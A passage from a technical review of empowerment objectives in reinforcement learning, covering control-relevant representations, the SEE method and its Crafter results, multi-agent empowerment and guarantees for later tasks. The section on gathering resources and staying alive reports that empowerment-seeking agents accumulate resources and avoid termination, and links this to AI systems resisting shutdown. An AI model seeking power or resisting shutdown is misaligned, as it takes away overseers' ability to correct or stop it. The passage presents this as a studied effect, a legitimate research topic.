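Levy and colleagues' encoder, by contrast, has to distinguish the two button layouts, because the policy takes the encoder's output as input. A sufficient statistic predicts what each action leads to, and pressing A leads to different results in the two layouts. The same conflict appears in the three rooms with different working switches, where an agent can have the same two skills in every room, lighting the lamp and leaving it dark. The decoder can identify the skill from the lamp alone, so φ can merge the rooms, but a policy whose encoder merges them has 0 bits of control.

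Bastankhah and colleagues avoid this conflict while training skills because their policy receives the full state. The conflict could arise if someone reuses φ as the input to a new policy, since that input would not show which button does what. The table shows which situations each representation merges if it keeps only what its role requires.

| Two situations | Forward representation | Backward representation | Encoder that feeds the policy |
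|---|---|---|---|
| Same place, different wall colour | Merges | Merges | Can merge |
| Door locked or open by chance | Separates | Merges | Separates |
| Left or right porch, with the hall straight ahead | Merges | Separates | Can merge |
| Buttons normal or swapped by chance | Merges | Merges | Separates |

### How irrelevant features drop out

Much of what an agent observes doesn't affect what it can do. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) give the example of a 1993 video game whose file grew from 8 MB to 5.8 GB when its makers re-released it in 2019 with similar gameplay and new graphics.

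To say precisely what should drop out, Bastankhah and colleagues split the state into three parts that change as follows:

p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) = p(y_{t+1} | y_t, w_t, a_t) × p(w_{t+1} | w_t) × p(e_{t+1} | e_t).

The control-relevant features are y, which the agent can control, and w, which it cannot control but which alters what its actions do. The third feature, e, is noise because the agent cannot control it and it has no effect on y or w. On the windy bridge, y is the agent's position, w is the wind, and e might be a flickering street lamp.

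Nothing the agent does affects e, so the final value of e by itself contains no information about the skill. A policy could still react to e during a run, but the main part of the proof shows that this gains nothing. The proof takes the final value of e for which the skills carry the most information about the relevant features, and replaces each skill with one that ignores e. In each situation, the new skill chooses actions with the same probabilities as the old one did, on average, in runs where e ended at that value. Because e does not affect how the relevant features change, the new skills lead to the same relevant outcomes as the old ones did in those runs. They therefore carry at least as much information as the old skills did on average across the final values of e.

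This proves that at least one best set of skills ignores e, but other equally good sets may depend on it. Suppose the street lamp is red or green at random. One code could mean "go left" under red and "go right" under green, and the other could mean the opposite. The two codes carry a full bit, but reading them requires knowing the lamp's starting colour, so φ has to record it.

Bastankhah and colleagues therefore add a second minimality assumption, that among policies leading to the same distribution of outcomes from every start, training selects the one whose actions depend least on the state. This excludes pointless reactions, such as using the lamp's colour to choose between two identical buttons. Strictly, it does not exclude the colour-dependent codes, because no policy that ignores the lamp leads to the same outcomes as those codes from every start. The conclusion also requires each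 code to have the same meaning regardless of the noise.

A random stopping time creates another exception. Suppose an agent steps left or right and then has to move back and forth between those two positions, while a sign on the wall alternates between "odd" and "even". If the process continues after each step with probability 0.9, the agent's final position alone gives about 0.002 bits of information about its first step. The position and the sign together give the full bit, because the sign shows whether the number of steps was odd or even. The sign is noise by the definition above, yet ψ has to record it. The proof assumes that the final noise and the final position are independent given the start and the skill, but a shared random stopping time can make them dependent. If every skill lasts a fixed number of steps, the sign adds no information.

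Noise can also share a cause with something relevant. Wind that pushes the agent may also shake the leaves on a tree, so the leaves would be a clue to the wind. Bastankhah and colleagues extend their result to this case by assuming that once the agent knows the current wind, the leaves give no further information about the past wind.

### When all the relevant features survive

The encoder must keep the relevant features as well as ignore noise, since an encoder that discarded everything would also ignore noise. ψ keeps all the relevant features if they change deterministically and if, for any two states that differ in them, there is a starting state from which the agent can reach either one in the number of steps a skill lasts.

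The proof relies on the best skills together visiting every reachable state. If a policy could reach a state that no skill visits, the divergence of its outcomes from the pooled outcomes would be infinite, and the agent would gain information by adding that policy as a skill. Any two reachable states are therefore each the destination of some skill. Without randomness, no skill leads from the same start to both, so the two states give different evidence about which skill was used. In 50 random environments with five states each, every pair of states had different backward representations, as predicted.

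The requirement of an equal number of steps can be hard to meet even when all places are close together. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) study it in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, for a method that predicts actions instead of skills. In one of their examples, two one-way loops leave a junction and return to it. The long loop passes through B and C and takes three steps, and the short one passes through D and takes two. Every place can be reached from every other within three steps, but no start leads to both C and D in the same number of steps until that number is four. In four steps from the junction, an agent can go round the short loop and on to C, or round the long loop and on to D. With skills of three steps, nothing forces ψ to separate C from D.

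Levine and colleagues show that if the farthest states in an environment are N steps apart, and two given states can be reached from the same start in the same number of steps, then this takes at most 2N² + N steps, or 210 for N = 10. In a periodic environment, there may be no such number. For example, an agent on a chessboard that has to move to an adjacent square at every step can never reach a black and a white square from the same start in the same number of steps. An agent that can stand still avoids the problem, because it can start at one of the two states and either walk to the other or wait where it is for the same number of steps.

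When the dynamics are random, φ and ψ can both lose a relevant feature. In the earlier example, the states H and K differ only in the effects of an action that the best skills never use, so φ merges them. If a coin toss decides whether the agent arrives at H or K, ψ merges them too, and the decoder retains no information about the difference. Bastankhah and colleagues use this case to prove that φ and ψ together are not guaranteed to preserve every relevant feature in general.

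### Tests with added noise

Bastankhah and colleagues tested whether trained networks ignore noise by adding features that the agent could not affect to three simulated environments. They added five random numbers to the two coordinates in PointMaze, ten to the 29 numbers that describe an ant, and 10 by 10 colour pixels of noise to the 64-by-64 images of a kitchen with a robot arm. The noise was correlated over time, so its past values helped to predict the next. After training each agent with METRA, they varied one feature at a time and measured how much the representation changed. In all three environments, the representation's variance was at least about 1,000 times larger when they varied relevant features than when they varied noise.

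In further tests in PointMaze, a linear function of the representation recovered both coordinates almost perfectly, so the encoder had not simply discarded most of its input. An encoder trained on noise without correlations also ignored noise that was correlated over time or between dimensions. Small networks might ignore noise for lack of capacity, so the researchers enlarged the policy from two layers to five, used an eight-layer decoder, and lengthened the skill code from 2 to 16 coordinates. The representation still varied little with the noise.

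Bastankhah and colleagues also froze each encoder and trained a new agent on its output, using a reward that gave frequent feedback. In all three environments, this agent earned substantially more reward than one that received the raw, noisy state. The comparison shows that removing noise is useful, but not that METRA's encoder is better than one trained in some other way.

The experiments also support the theorems only indirectly, because METRA's training objective separately discourages encoding noise. It limits the average distance the representation can move per step, and using any of that distance to follow noise lowers the encoder's score. METRA also uses one encoder for starts and outcomes, so these tests cannot show whether φ and ψ each behave as predicted.

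### Predicting actions, rewards or future states

Other methods also try to separate relevant features from noise. An inverse-dynamics model learns to infer an action from the states before and after it. Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State, looks further ahead. It trains an encoder f to predict the first action on the way from one observation to another k steps later, with the loss

−log p(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k).

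AC-State also limits how much information the encoder f can retain, because a raw image would predict the action at least as well as its encoding. In one experiment, a real robot arm moved between nine positions in front of a camera. A model limited to one step ahead merged three of the positions, while AC-State recovered all nine.

The decoder in empowerment training is similar to an inverse-dynamics model, but it identifies a skill instead of an action. Bastankhah and colleagues argue that it has less need for an explicit limit on what the representation keeps, because most implementations use the decoder's output as the representation. Inverse-dynamics methods use an inner layer, which can hold details that never affect the prediction.

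AC-State's guarantee assumes that the policy that collected the data did not react to noise. Bastankhah and colleagues tested what happens when the policy does react, using a maze with one noisy feature. They generated actions by mixing steps towards a goal with steps that depended on the noise. AC-State's representation largely ignored the noise when the goal had a weight of 95%, but recorded more of it at 60% and more still at 20%. This is expected, because a feature that influenced the agent's actions also helps to predict them.

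The test broke the assumption that the agent doesn't react to noise. Lamb and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random meets this assumption, but random actions explore poorly. In a maze where a third of the actions sent the agent back to a corner, a random policy failed to reach much of the maze. Lamb and colleagues solved this by using the learned representation to plan routes to rarely visited states. Bastankhah and colleagues object that the planner needs a finite list of states, 120 in the published code, which makes it hard to use in large or continuous environments.

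Bisimulation groups states that lead to similar rewards and similar futures. If the reward does not depend on noise, the coarsest such grouping ignores noise too. But a common way of learning it uses a network that predicts the next representation, and this network can pick up any predictable noise. In Bastankhah and colleagues' maze, the learned representation ignored noise that was independent from one step to the next but kept noise that was correlated over time. When the reward depended only on the horizontal coordinate, the representation also became much less sensitive to the vertical one. That may suit an agent with a single known task, but it could be a handicap if the task changes.

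Successor representations describe a state by the future states that a given policy is expected to visit, but they don't specify which policy to use. If two versions of a game differ only in that the jump and crouch buttons are swapped, a policy that presses the same button in both will jump in one and crouch in the other. The two versions then get different representations even though they offer the same options. Learning a representation that ignores the swap would require a policy that already adjusts for it.

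### Why it matters how the data were gathered

Video is plentiful but usually lacks action labels. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) proves that when noise is correlated over time, like people walking past in the background, learning from video can require exponentially more data than learning from recordings with action labels. A passer-by and a robot may both move smoothly and predictably, so without the labels it is hard to tell which of them the actions control.

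An encoder can learn which features actions control from data that someone else collected, if the data includes action labels. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained an encoder on recorded transitions, using one loss for predicting the next representation and another for inferring the action. In a simple test, the actions moved one dot while a second dot moved at random. The representation used essentially two of its 64 available dimensions, and those two tracked the controlled dot. In another test, the actions moved a triangle without turning it, and images reconstructed from the representation showed a blur averaged over all its orientations. When the actions could also turn the triangle, the reconstructed images showed its orientation sharply.

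The actions in these small tests were random. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that a biased policy could produce distractors that correlate with actions but are not controlled by them. For example, if a driver brakes whenever the car ahead shows its brake lights, those lights help predict the driver's action, so an encoder trained to infer actions may keep them.

Whether the actions were independent of the noise therefore matters more than who collected the data. Theories of causation have the same requirement. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) explain that an ideal intervention changes a variable without being caused by the variables under study. Random actions meet this standard, unlike actions that depend on the noise.

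Bastankhah and colleagues favour empowerment because it determines both how the agent collects data and what it learns from them. The agent does not need a list of noisy features in advance, and it has a reason to try actions with distinct effects, which random behaviour might take a long time to discover. But the theorem applies only to skills that already maximise empowerment. Early in training, a policy may react to noise by accident, and the theorem does not guarantee that further training will correct this.

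### Partial observation and causal structure

Bastankhah and colleagues' proofs assume that the agent observes the full state, but many robots do not. For example, an encoder that receives one camera image at a time cannot represent a ball's velocity, even when it is relevant. Ivashkov and colleagues' method has the same limitation, and they suggest giving the encoder a short history of observations. How φ and ψ would behave without full observation is an open question.

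A representation may also contain every relevant feature without showing how the features affect one another. On the windy bridge, an encoder might mix position and wind into the same few numbers. Those numbers could be enough for choosing good actions, but they would not show that the wind moves the agent and not the reverse. Bastankhah and colleagues say it is unclear whether empowerment training can recover this causal structure. Yiu and colleagues argue that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model. Their argument is conceptual, and they note that a formal link between the two theories is still missing.

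## How agents behave when they seek out empowered states

A good encoder helps an agent use whatever control its surroundings offer. An agent that can move can also gain control by going somewhere that offers more. To do this it has to compare places, which it can only do fairly if it has practised skills in each of them. Ji and colleagues built a training method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), on this idea.

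### Using skills to rate a state

SEE trains two policies. The skill policy carries out skills, as in earlier methods. The seeking policy takes no skill code as input and learns to reach states from which the skills have the most distinct results.

The skill policy's own training signal supplies the ratings. Skills earn the usual decoder reward at every step, and a critic learns to predict its discounted total, scaled by 1 − γ. Averaged over skills, this total is a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the starting state. To rate a state s, the program draws eight skill codes, looks up the critic's prediction for each skill if it started at s, and averages them:

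Ê(s) = ⅛ Σ Q(s, a_k; s, z_k).

The state appears twice because it is both the current state and the context. The seeking policy maximises the average of Σ γᵗ Ê(s_t), so it earns reward for every step it spends in a state where Ê is high, not just for arriving there.

In each training episode, the seeking policy runs for 100 steps, then a randomly drawn skill runs for 300 steps in the robot simulations or up to 900 in Crafter. As the seeking policy changes, skills begin in new places and the ratings there improve. Ji and colleagues prove that refitting the decoder and then improving the skills never reduces the information available from a given start. The proof assumes a perfect decoder and exact policy improvement, and they acknowledge that neural networks provide neither.

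### Reaching the centre, the ball and the cubes

Ji and colleagues first tested SEE in three physics simulations. In Ant, a four-legged robot shares a walled arena with a ball, and the outcome includes all 42 numbers that describe the robot and ball. The trained seeking policy walked the robot to the middle of the arena and kept it there, and the skills then spread out across the floor. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues had also found the highest potential empowerment at the centre of a small grid world.

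In AntSoccer, the outcome is only the ball's two coordinates. Under the seeking policy, the ant walked up to the ball, and under the skills it kicked and dribbled the ball in different directions. In BuilderBench, the outcome is the position of three cubes in a corner. A robot gripper moved behind the cubes and waited there, then used its skills to knock them in different directions.

The ant's walk to the ball in AntSoccer is weaker evidence of empowerment-seeking than it appears, because the ball starts at the centre of the arena and an agent that simply preferred the centre would take the same path. The ant also starts most of the way there. The kicking is more convincing, because a preference for open space would not explain it.

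For comparison, Ji and colleagues trained agents with Mohamed and Rezende's variational method and with Latent-GCE, both of which measure the control that fixed action sequences provide. In Ant, these agents barely moved. In AntSoccer, they did not reliably approach the ball, and the Latent-GCE agents sometimes kicked it into a corner, where they should have had less control over it. In BuilderBench, they disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for both methods themselves, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

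### Achievements in Crafter

Craftax-Classic is a harder test. The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing the part of the world it can see, and it has to find materials, make tools, eat, drink and fight. The game records 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, placing a table and waking up. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) classes four of them as hard because a standard reinforcement learning agent did not master them: collecting a diamond, defeating a zombie, making an iron pickaxe and making an iron sword.

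Without any reward for achievements, SEE's agents unlocked 7 to 8 per episode after a billion steps. The best earlier figure for an intrinsic objective was about 5.5, from a method that Mohamed, Ji and colleagues introduced in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026). Their method rewards an agent for reaching states with unpredictable futures. In the ideal case, the reward for an action is

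r(s, a) = −D(p(future state | s, a) ‖ p(future state)),

where the second distribution pools all the future states in the agent's stored experience. The reward is highest when an action reveals little about which of the familiar states will follow. Empowerment, by contrast, is high when each skill's outcomes differ from the pool of outcomes available from the same start.

The comparison is not entirely even. SEE used another 0.9 uncounted simulated steps per counted step to train its decoder, so a billion counted steps correspond to about 1.9 billion in total. The paper's list of settings also gives a full run as two billion counted steps. On that schedule, the reward at one billion steps would still have been less than halfway through its gradual change into a true information bound.

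That change, which phases in the second term of the contrastive bound, affects the score. Ji and colleagues got the highest score, more than nine achievements unlocked, by leaving the term out for the whole run, but without it the reward does not measure empowerment. Agents unlocked far fewer achievements when the reward included the term from the start.

### How much the choice of outcome adds

In Crafter, the outcome is the agent's inventory, which takes up 12 of the 1,345 numbers in the observation. The policies see the whole observation, but only changes to the inventory count as control. Ji and colleagues excluded health, hunger and thirst because full control over them would also require skills for making them worse, such as losing health. More generally, they wanted to keep agents from gaining empowerment by adjusting things nobody cares about, like the dial with 128 settings.

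Restricting the outcome to the inventory is a substantial hint from the designer. Twelve of the 22 achievements involve collecting a material or making a tool, which adds an item to the inventory. Another four involve placing something, which uses up materials. Ji and colleagues describe the achievement count as independent of mutual information, and it is not part of the training objective. But an agent that learns to vary its inventory will unlock achievements as it does so. Mohamed and colleagues define their reward over future states as a whole, so part of SEE's lead may come from the restricted outcome.

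The hint is still much weaker than a reward. A designer who chooses the ball's position as the outcome is roughly telling the agent which object matters, without specifying where the ball should go or how an ant should kick it. Even this might be difficult in open-ended systems, because designers would have to know in advance which parts of the world are worth controlling.

### Removing parts of the method

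Ji and colleagues also trained agents without the switch between policies. The seeking policy ran alone in a quarter of the episodes, and skills ran from the original starting state in the rest. The agents still learned meaningful skills from that state, but their seeking policies ended far from the centre in Ant and far from the cubes in BuilderBench, and they unlocked few achievements in Crafter. This is the most direct evidence that agents need to practise skills from many starting states. A critic trained mainly on skills from one starting state has little data for rating other states, so the seeking policy follows unreliable ratings.

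Varied practice allowed the decoder to overfit to the starting context. To measure control from a particular start, SEE can copy the state where the switch happens and run new skills from the copy. In Ant, a decoder trained this way learned to recognise skills from tiny disturbances. Its information score was high, but the agent hardly moved under the seeking policy.

For the robot simulations, Ji and colleagues therefore let any state along a skill's path serve as the start of a training example, which gives the decoder many more starts to learn from. The drawback is that the score may no longer measure control alone:

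I(Z; S₀, S₊) = I(Z; S₀) + I(Z; S₊ | S₀).

The first term on the right is zero if the program draws the skill at S₀, but not if S₀ comes from the middle of a skill. An ant halfway through a walk north is probably already in the north, so the skill can be inferred from its position alone.

Training on mixed starts and training on copied states worked about equally well in BuilderBench, while mixed starts led to longer kicks in AntSoccer. In Crafter, mixed starts produced many achievements, but the empowerment estimates collapsed, so Ji and colleagues used copied states.

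SEE agents explored less when trained with a more flexible decoder. SEE's usual decoder, like CSF's, scores a skill by how far the representation moves in the direction of z. The flexible one passes both states through a general network, g(s, s₊), and takes the dot product of its output with z. In AntSoccer, agents trained with the flexible decoder moved the ball into 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares over training, compared with 539 for the usual decoder, and their final skills barely moved the ball. In Ant, estimated empowerment was higher with the flexible decoder, but the ant explored less and ended far from the centre.

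These results help explain why mutual information alone has been an unreliable guide. In the robot simulations, Ji and colleagues also add random noise to the states before the decoder receives them, so that it cannot rely on differences smaller than the noise. The good behaviour of SEE's agents therefore depends on the form of the decoder, the noise and the choice of outcome, as well as the goal of maximising control. Each ablation had only three training runs, compared with five for the main method, but the differences in behaviour were large.

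### Gathering resources and staying alive

SEE's agents in Crafter gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. In one recorded episode, the seeking policy collected wood, placed a table and made a wooden sword. From there, different skills made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace, slept or defeated an enemy. Ji and colleagues describe the seeking policy as accumulating power and the skills as spending it.

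Early in training, agents also surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues interpret as building a house for defence against enemies. Agents dodged or killed zombies and skeletons too. The main examples of tool use, building and survival each come from a single training run. Ji and colleagues also show placed tiles from the other four runs, but they selected the episodes, so we can't tell how often agents build. The purpose of the building is also uncertain, because placing a plant or table changes the inventory by using up materials, whether or not it keeps enemies out.

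The empowerment objective leads an agent to gather resources even when no task requires them, because more materials give it more control. An agent with one piece of wood that it can keep or spend has two possible inventories, or 1 bit of control. With one piece each of three materials that it can spend independently, it has eight possible inventories, or 3 bits.

Agents that seek empowerment also avoid termination, because a dead agent has zero empowerment and so loses the reward from every later step. If an agent stays at 2 bits indefinitely and γ is 0.95, its discounted total is 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40, while an agent that dies immediately gets nothing. This incentive exists even though the objective has no term for death. Ji and colleagues report that agents trained with an explicit reward for survival learned only to survive and did not learn complex crafting.

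An agent that maximises empowerment pursues control for its own sake, so we can predict that it will gather resources, and avoid being shut down if shutdown ends its control, without knowing its further goals or whether it has any. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power relies instead on instrumental convergence, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes roughly as the idea that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals. On that account, an agent gathers resources because they help it achieve another goal.

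*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) describes an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same immediate reward but different amounts of control. An agent that seeks only reward might be indifferent, whereas one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more control. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that such behaviour could conflict with human interests and lead to manipulation or exploitation if nothing moderates it.

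Their larger claim, that even an ideal reward-maximising agent ends up maximising empowerment, is less well supported. They study Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to predict its own actions, and reinterpret the difference between its policy and the optimal one as the gap between a bound on empowerment and its true value. This gap closes as the agent learns, which makes the estimate of empowerment accurate but not necessarily high. For example, an agent in a dead end may have no control even if its decoder is perfect.

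Ji and colleagues present resource gathering and survival as long-predicted benefits of empowerment that they can now demonstrate at scale, while Hayashi and Takahashi see these tendencies as a reason to design safeguards. The experiments support both views, because the objective that led an agent to make a pickaxe without instruction would also give it a reason to resist losing its tools.

### Pre-training a policy to seek control

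Schneider and colleagues tested whether a policy trained to seek empowerment could learn a later task faster. They computed the exact empowerment of every cell in a small grid world, trained a policy with those values as its reward, and then continued training the same network to reach a chosen cell. The pre-training reward was a weighted sum of empowerment over horizons of up to about 32 steps, with the weight falling 5% for each additional step. Results depended strongly on the horizon when the reward used only one, but hardly at all on how fast the weights fell when it combined many.

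One kind of pre-training taught the network to copy the action probabilities that make the most of the control available in each cell, as computed by the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Another taught it to move to cells with higher empowerment. With REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, both helped the agent reach its goals with less practice than a network without pre-training needed, and learning to move to empowered cells helped more.

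The researchers fine-tuned a separate policy for every possible goal with REINFORCE and an actor-critic method, which took 835 runs per algorithm. Pre-training helped both, though it helped the actor-critic method less. They also tested two more advanced algorithms, DQN and PPO, with images as input and a new random goal in each episode. With pre-training, DQN learned somewhat faster and reached a better final result, while PPO showed no clear improvement. Pre-training also helped REINFORCE agents in a version of the grid where 20% of moves went sideways.

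Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes learning less erratic, and that advanced algorithms benefit less because they already have ways to stabilize it. A simpler explanation may be that the most empowered cells tend to be central, so an agent that has learned to walk to one starts its search close to many goals. Pre-training on an arbitrary central goal might help as much, but the study did not include that comparison. The pre-trained REINFORCE agents also had 16 million steps of experience before fine-tuning, which used another 16 million. Pre-training therefore reduces total training only if one round of it serves many later tasks.

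### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

SEE has to run skills in the environment to rate a state, which is expensive for a real robot. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate empowerment from recordings of other behaviour instead. Their method relies on the fact that a skill's information depends only on how often the skill leads to each future state. These frequencies obey a recursion:

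p_z(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ) 1(s₊ = s) + γ × average of p_z(s₊ | s′).

Here 1(s₊ = s) equals 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise, and s′ is the next state. A network can therefore learn where a skill would lead by combining single recorded steps, even if nobody ran the skill. Another network adjusts 50 skills to make their predicted futures more distinct, with a penalty for straying far from the recorded actions. The estimate is the information in the final set of skills.

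In a noiseless simulation, skills can count as fully distinct no matter how close their paths are, so Garg and colleagues add a little noise to the skills' actions.

Nobody can compute the true empowerment in these simulations, so Garg and colleagues checked whether their maps of estimated empowerment looked sensible. In a maze, the estimate was highest at two corridor junctions and low in dead ends. It fell sharply at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. In the soccer arena, it peaked around the ball, including when the ball was off-centre or in a corner. This supports Ji and colleagues' interpretation of AntSoccer, where the ball and the centre coincided. For a robot arm, the estimate rose as the gripper reached a cube and fell once the arm had lifted it, because the gripper then had to stay closed to keep control. Garg and colleagues also adapted four existing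 estimators to recorded data, and none produced a comparable map.

The empowerment estimate can depend more on the recordings than on the location. In one soccer dataset, nearly all the recordings near the ball showed the ant dribbling. With a tenfold larger penalty for departing from recorded actions, every skill made the ant dribble near the ball, so the decoder could not tell the skills apart. Estimated empowerment was therefore low near the ball, where it should have been highest.

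Garg and colleagues used the finished empowerment estimates to guide exploration in tasks where an agent receives no reward until it reaches a goal. They trained a network to predict the highest empowerment anywhere on the path that contains a given action, and based the agent's bonus on that prediction. An agent that passes through a junction and continues into a dead end therefore keeps its bonus. They chose this over rewarding every step in an empowered state, as SEE does, because the agent might then never leave that state.

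The bonus improved on the basic learning method in five of the nine combinations of task and dataset, with five training runs for each combination, and made little difference in the other four. Those four included both soccer datasets, even though the soccer maps looked especially sensible. Garg and colleagues also chose the best of three bonus weights for each combination, which favours the bonus because the basic method has no such weight to tune.

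### Dominance, cooperation and flocks

When several agents seek control in the same environment, the actions of one can interfere with the control of another. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. For a single direction of movement, the capacity is

C = ½ log₂ [1 + signal / (sensor noise + interference)].

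If the signal is 15 and the sensor noise is 1, an agent alone has 2 bits of empowerment. Interference of 4 from a neighbour reduces this to 1 bit. In the full method, each agent in turn chooses the best distribution of actions given what the others are doing, until none can increase its own empowerment by changing only its own distribution. Each agent then acts to increase its empowerment at the next step. The agents do not learn, because the method has access to the equations of motion.

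Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums with an elastic cord between their tips. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and sensed only its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung its pendulum upright and kept it there, while the cord held the weaker agent's pendulum down. When their strengths were similar, both could get their pendulums upright, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. The objective rewards neither dominance nor cooperation, and which one emerged depended on the agents' relative strength.

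When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand pendulum reached the upright position over a much wider range of strengths. These included some at which it had failed when each agent maximised its own empowerment.

Another simulation modelled a flock of 125 agents that move at a constant speed and tend to align with their neighbours. Without empowerment, the whole flock soon moved in one direction and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. When each agent could also steer to increase its empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a flock of 100 agents where one was the leader and the rest served it, the followers aligned with one another and the leader moved against them.

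These patterns depend on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep open as many different future views of their neighbours as possible. Those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction. Shah and colleagues' agents sensed only their own heading and had no reason to keep others in view. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensor.

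## Whether general control prepares an agent for particular tasks

Salge and colleagues' AI Empowerment Hypothesis is that an agent maximising empowerment without a task will behave in ways that are "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". They also point out that if the goal is in a state with little empowerment, such as a dead end, an agent that only maximises empowerment will not go there. The hypothesis is more plausible for an agent that builds up control first and receives its task afterwards. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues study this case and reach what they call a partial answer, with one guarantee and several counterexamples.

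### Empowered states as centres

Suppose someone has to predict where an agent will end up without knowing which policy it will follow. The prediction q gives each outcome a probability. It will suit some policies better than others, and the KL divergence D(p‖q) measures how badly it fits a policy whose outcomes have the distribution p. Ji and colleagues prove that

E_pot(s₀) = min over q of max over p in P(s₀) of D(p‖q),

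where P(s₀) contains every distribution of outcomes that the agent can produce from s₀. Potential empowerment is therefore the divergence that remains between the best prediction and the policy it fits worst. If we think of the best prediction as the centre of P(s₀), this is the radius.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any set of skills and any prediction q, the skills' average divergence from q is

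I(Z;S₊) + D(pooled outcomes ‖ q).

This average is never below the mutual information, whatever the prediction, so the worst-fitting policy is always at least that far from the prediction. With the best possible skills, their pooled outcomes achieve this minimum. If any policy were farther from the pool than the mutual information, the agent could increase the mutual information by adding that policy as a skill. Eysenbach and colleagues had used this result to describe the best skills from a given distribution of starting states, and Ji and colleagues use it to compare starting states.

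Suppose an agent can choose among three destinations and always reaches the one it chooses. The best prediction gives each destination a probability of one third, and the radius is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. From another state, the agent reaches its chosen destination only 23 times in 30 and otherwise ends up at either of the other two with equal probability. The best prediction is the same, but the radius is only 0.57 bits.

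A state that is central in this sense need not be in the middle of the map. Ji and colleagues computed the empowerment of each state in a 5-by-5 grid with a hallway, where the agent needs a key to enter some areas. The agent starts at the bottom of the hallway and the key is at the top. An agent trained to seek empowerment went to the top, picked up the key and then moved to the middle cell. Being in that cell without the key is a different state, with a smaller radius. The key is a simple version of the corkscrew because the agent fetches it before having any particular reason to enter the locked areas.

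### Empowerment as time saved

Ji and colleagues also express empowerment as a saving in time. Imagine that an agent makes repeated attempts to reach an outcome s₊, each starting from s₀. It either draws a new skill at random for each attempt or keeps to one skill z. If H is the number of attempts until the first success, then

E_pot(s₀) = max over π of the average of [log E(H) − log E(H | z)],

where E(H) is the expected number of attempts with random skills and E(H | z) is the expected number with skill z. The average is over skills and the outcomes they lead to. The formula follows from the fact that an event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average.

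On the mountain with eight trails, a hiker who picks a trail at random each time needs eight attempts on average to reach a given destination, while one who always takes the right trail needs one. This reduction is log₂ 8 − log₂ 1 = 3 bits, where each bit halves the expected number of attempts.

Empowerment should be high at bottlenecks such as doorways, where the agent's choice of direction largely determines which region it reaches. In 8-by-8 grids divided by a wall with a narrow opening, Ji and colleagues found high empowerment at the opening when γ was 0.95. When γ was 0.5, so that only the next step or two mattered, the middle of each room also scored highly. The evidence for bottlenecks comes from these small grids, because the formula applies to any environment with discrete states and so does not show on its own that doorways score highly.

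The formula counts whole attempts from the same start, which suits an agent that is returned to that start after each attempt. Ji and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that begins each new skill where the last one ended. Their result uses a measure of distance in time that also works in continuous spaces, where the chance of reaching any exact point is usually zero.

### A guaranteed return for unknown tasks

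Being able to reach many outcomes is useful if a later task rewards one of them. To measure this benefit, Ji and colleagues suppose that the agent has already learned its skills when it finds out the reward r(s) for each state. It then chooses the skill with the highest average reward. Averaged over possible rewards, its return is

J(s₀) = average over r of [max over z of the average of r(S₊) under skill z].

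They draw each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance equals the number of states, so that splitting one state into two otherwise identical ones does not change the distribution of returns. An agent with only one skill has an expected return of zero, so any positive value of J comes from being able to choose between skills.

In any environment with finitely many states, they prove that

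J(s₀) ≥ I(Z;S₊) / (c√(2π)),

where the information is in nats and c is about 0.8. Two bits of control are 1.39 nats, so they guarantee an expected return of about 0.69.

The proof compares one skill with the pool of all skills. The difference between their average rewards is normally distributed, with a spread that depends on how much their outcome distributions differ. An agent that picks the better one gains reward in proportion to that spread. The proof then shows that skills cannot carry much information unless their outcomes differ substantially from the pool's.

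The guarantee is often far below the reward the agent would actually get. The table shows both figures for an agent whose skills each lead with certainty to a different destination. Both figures exclude the time spent at the start.

| Destinations | Information | Guaranteed return | Actual expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1.03 | 4.03 |
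| 16 | 4 bits | 1.37 | 7.06 |

The gap widens because the proof does not account for the advantage of choosing among many skills. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of destinations. They also found that the guarantee is loose when the agent has weak control.

Even so, this result is closer to practice than Eysenbach and colleagues' earlier one, in which the agent adapted by searching directly over distributions of states. Here the agent only has to choose among skills it already has, though it must know, or find out by trial, how much reward each skill would bring.

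### More information, lower returns

Starting points can't be ranked by their lower bounds, because unreliable skills affect information and reward differently. A state with a higher bound may still be a worse place for an agent to be when it receives a task.

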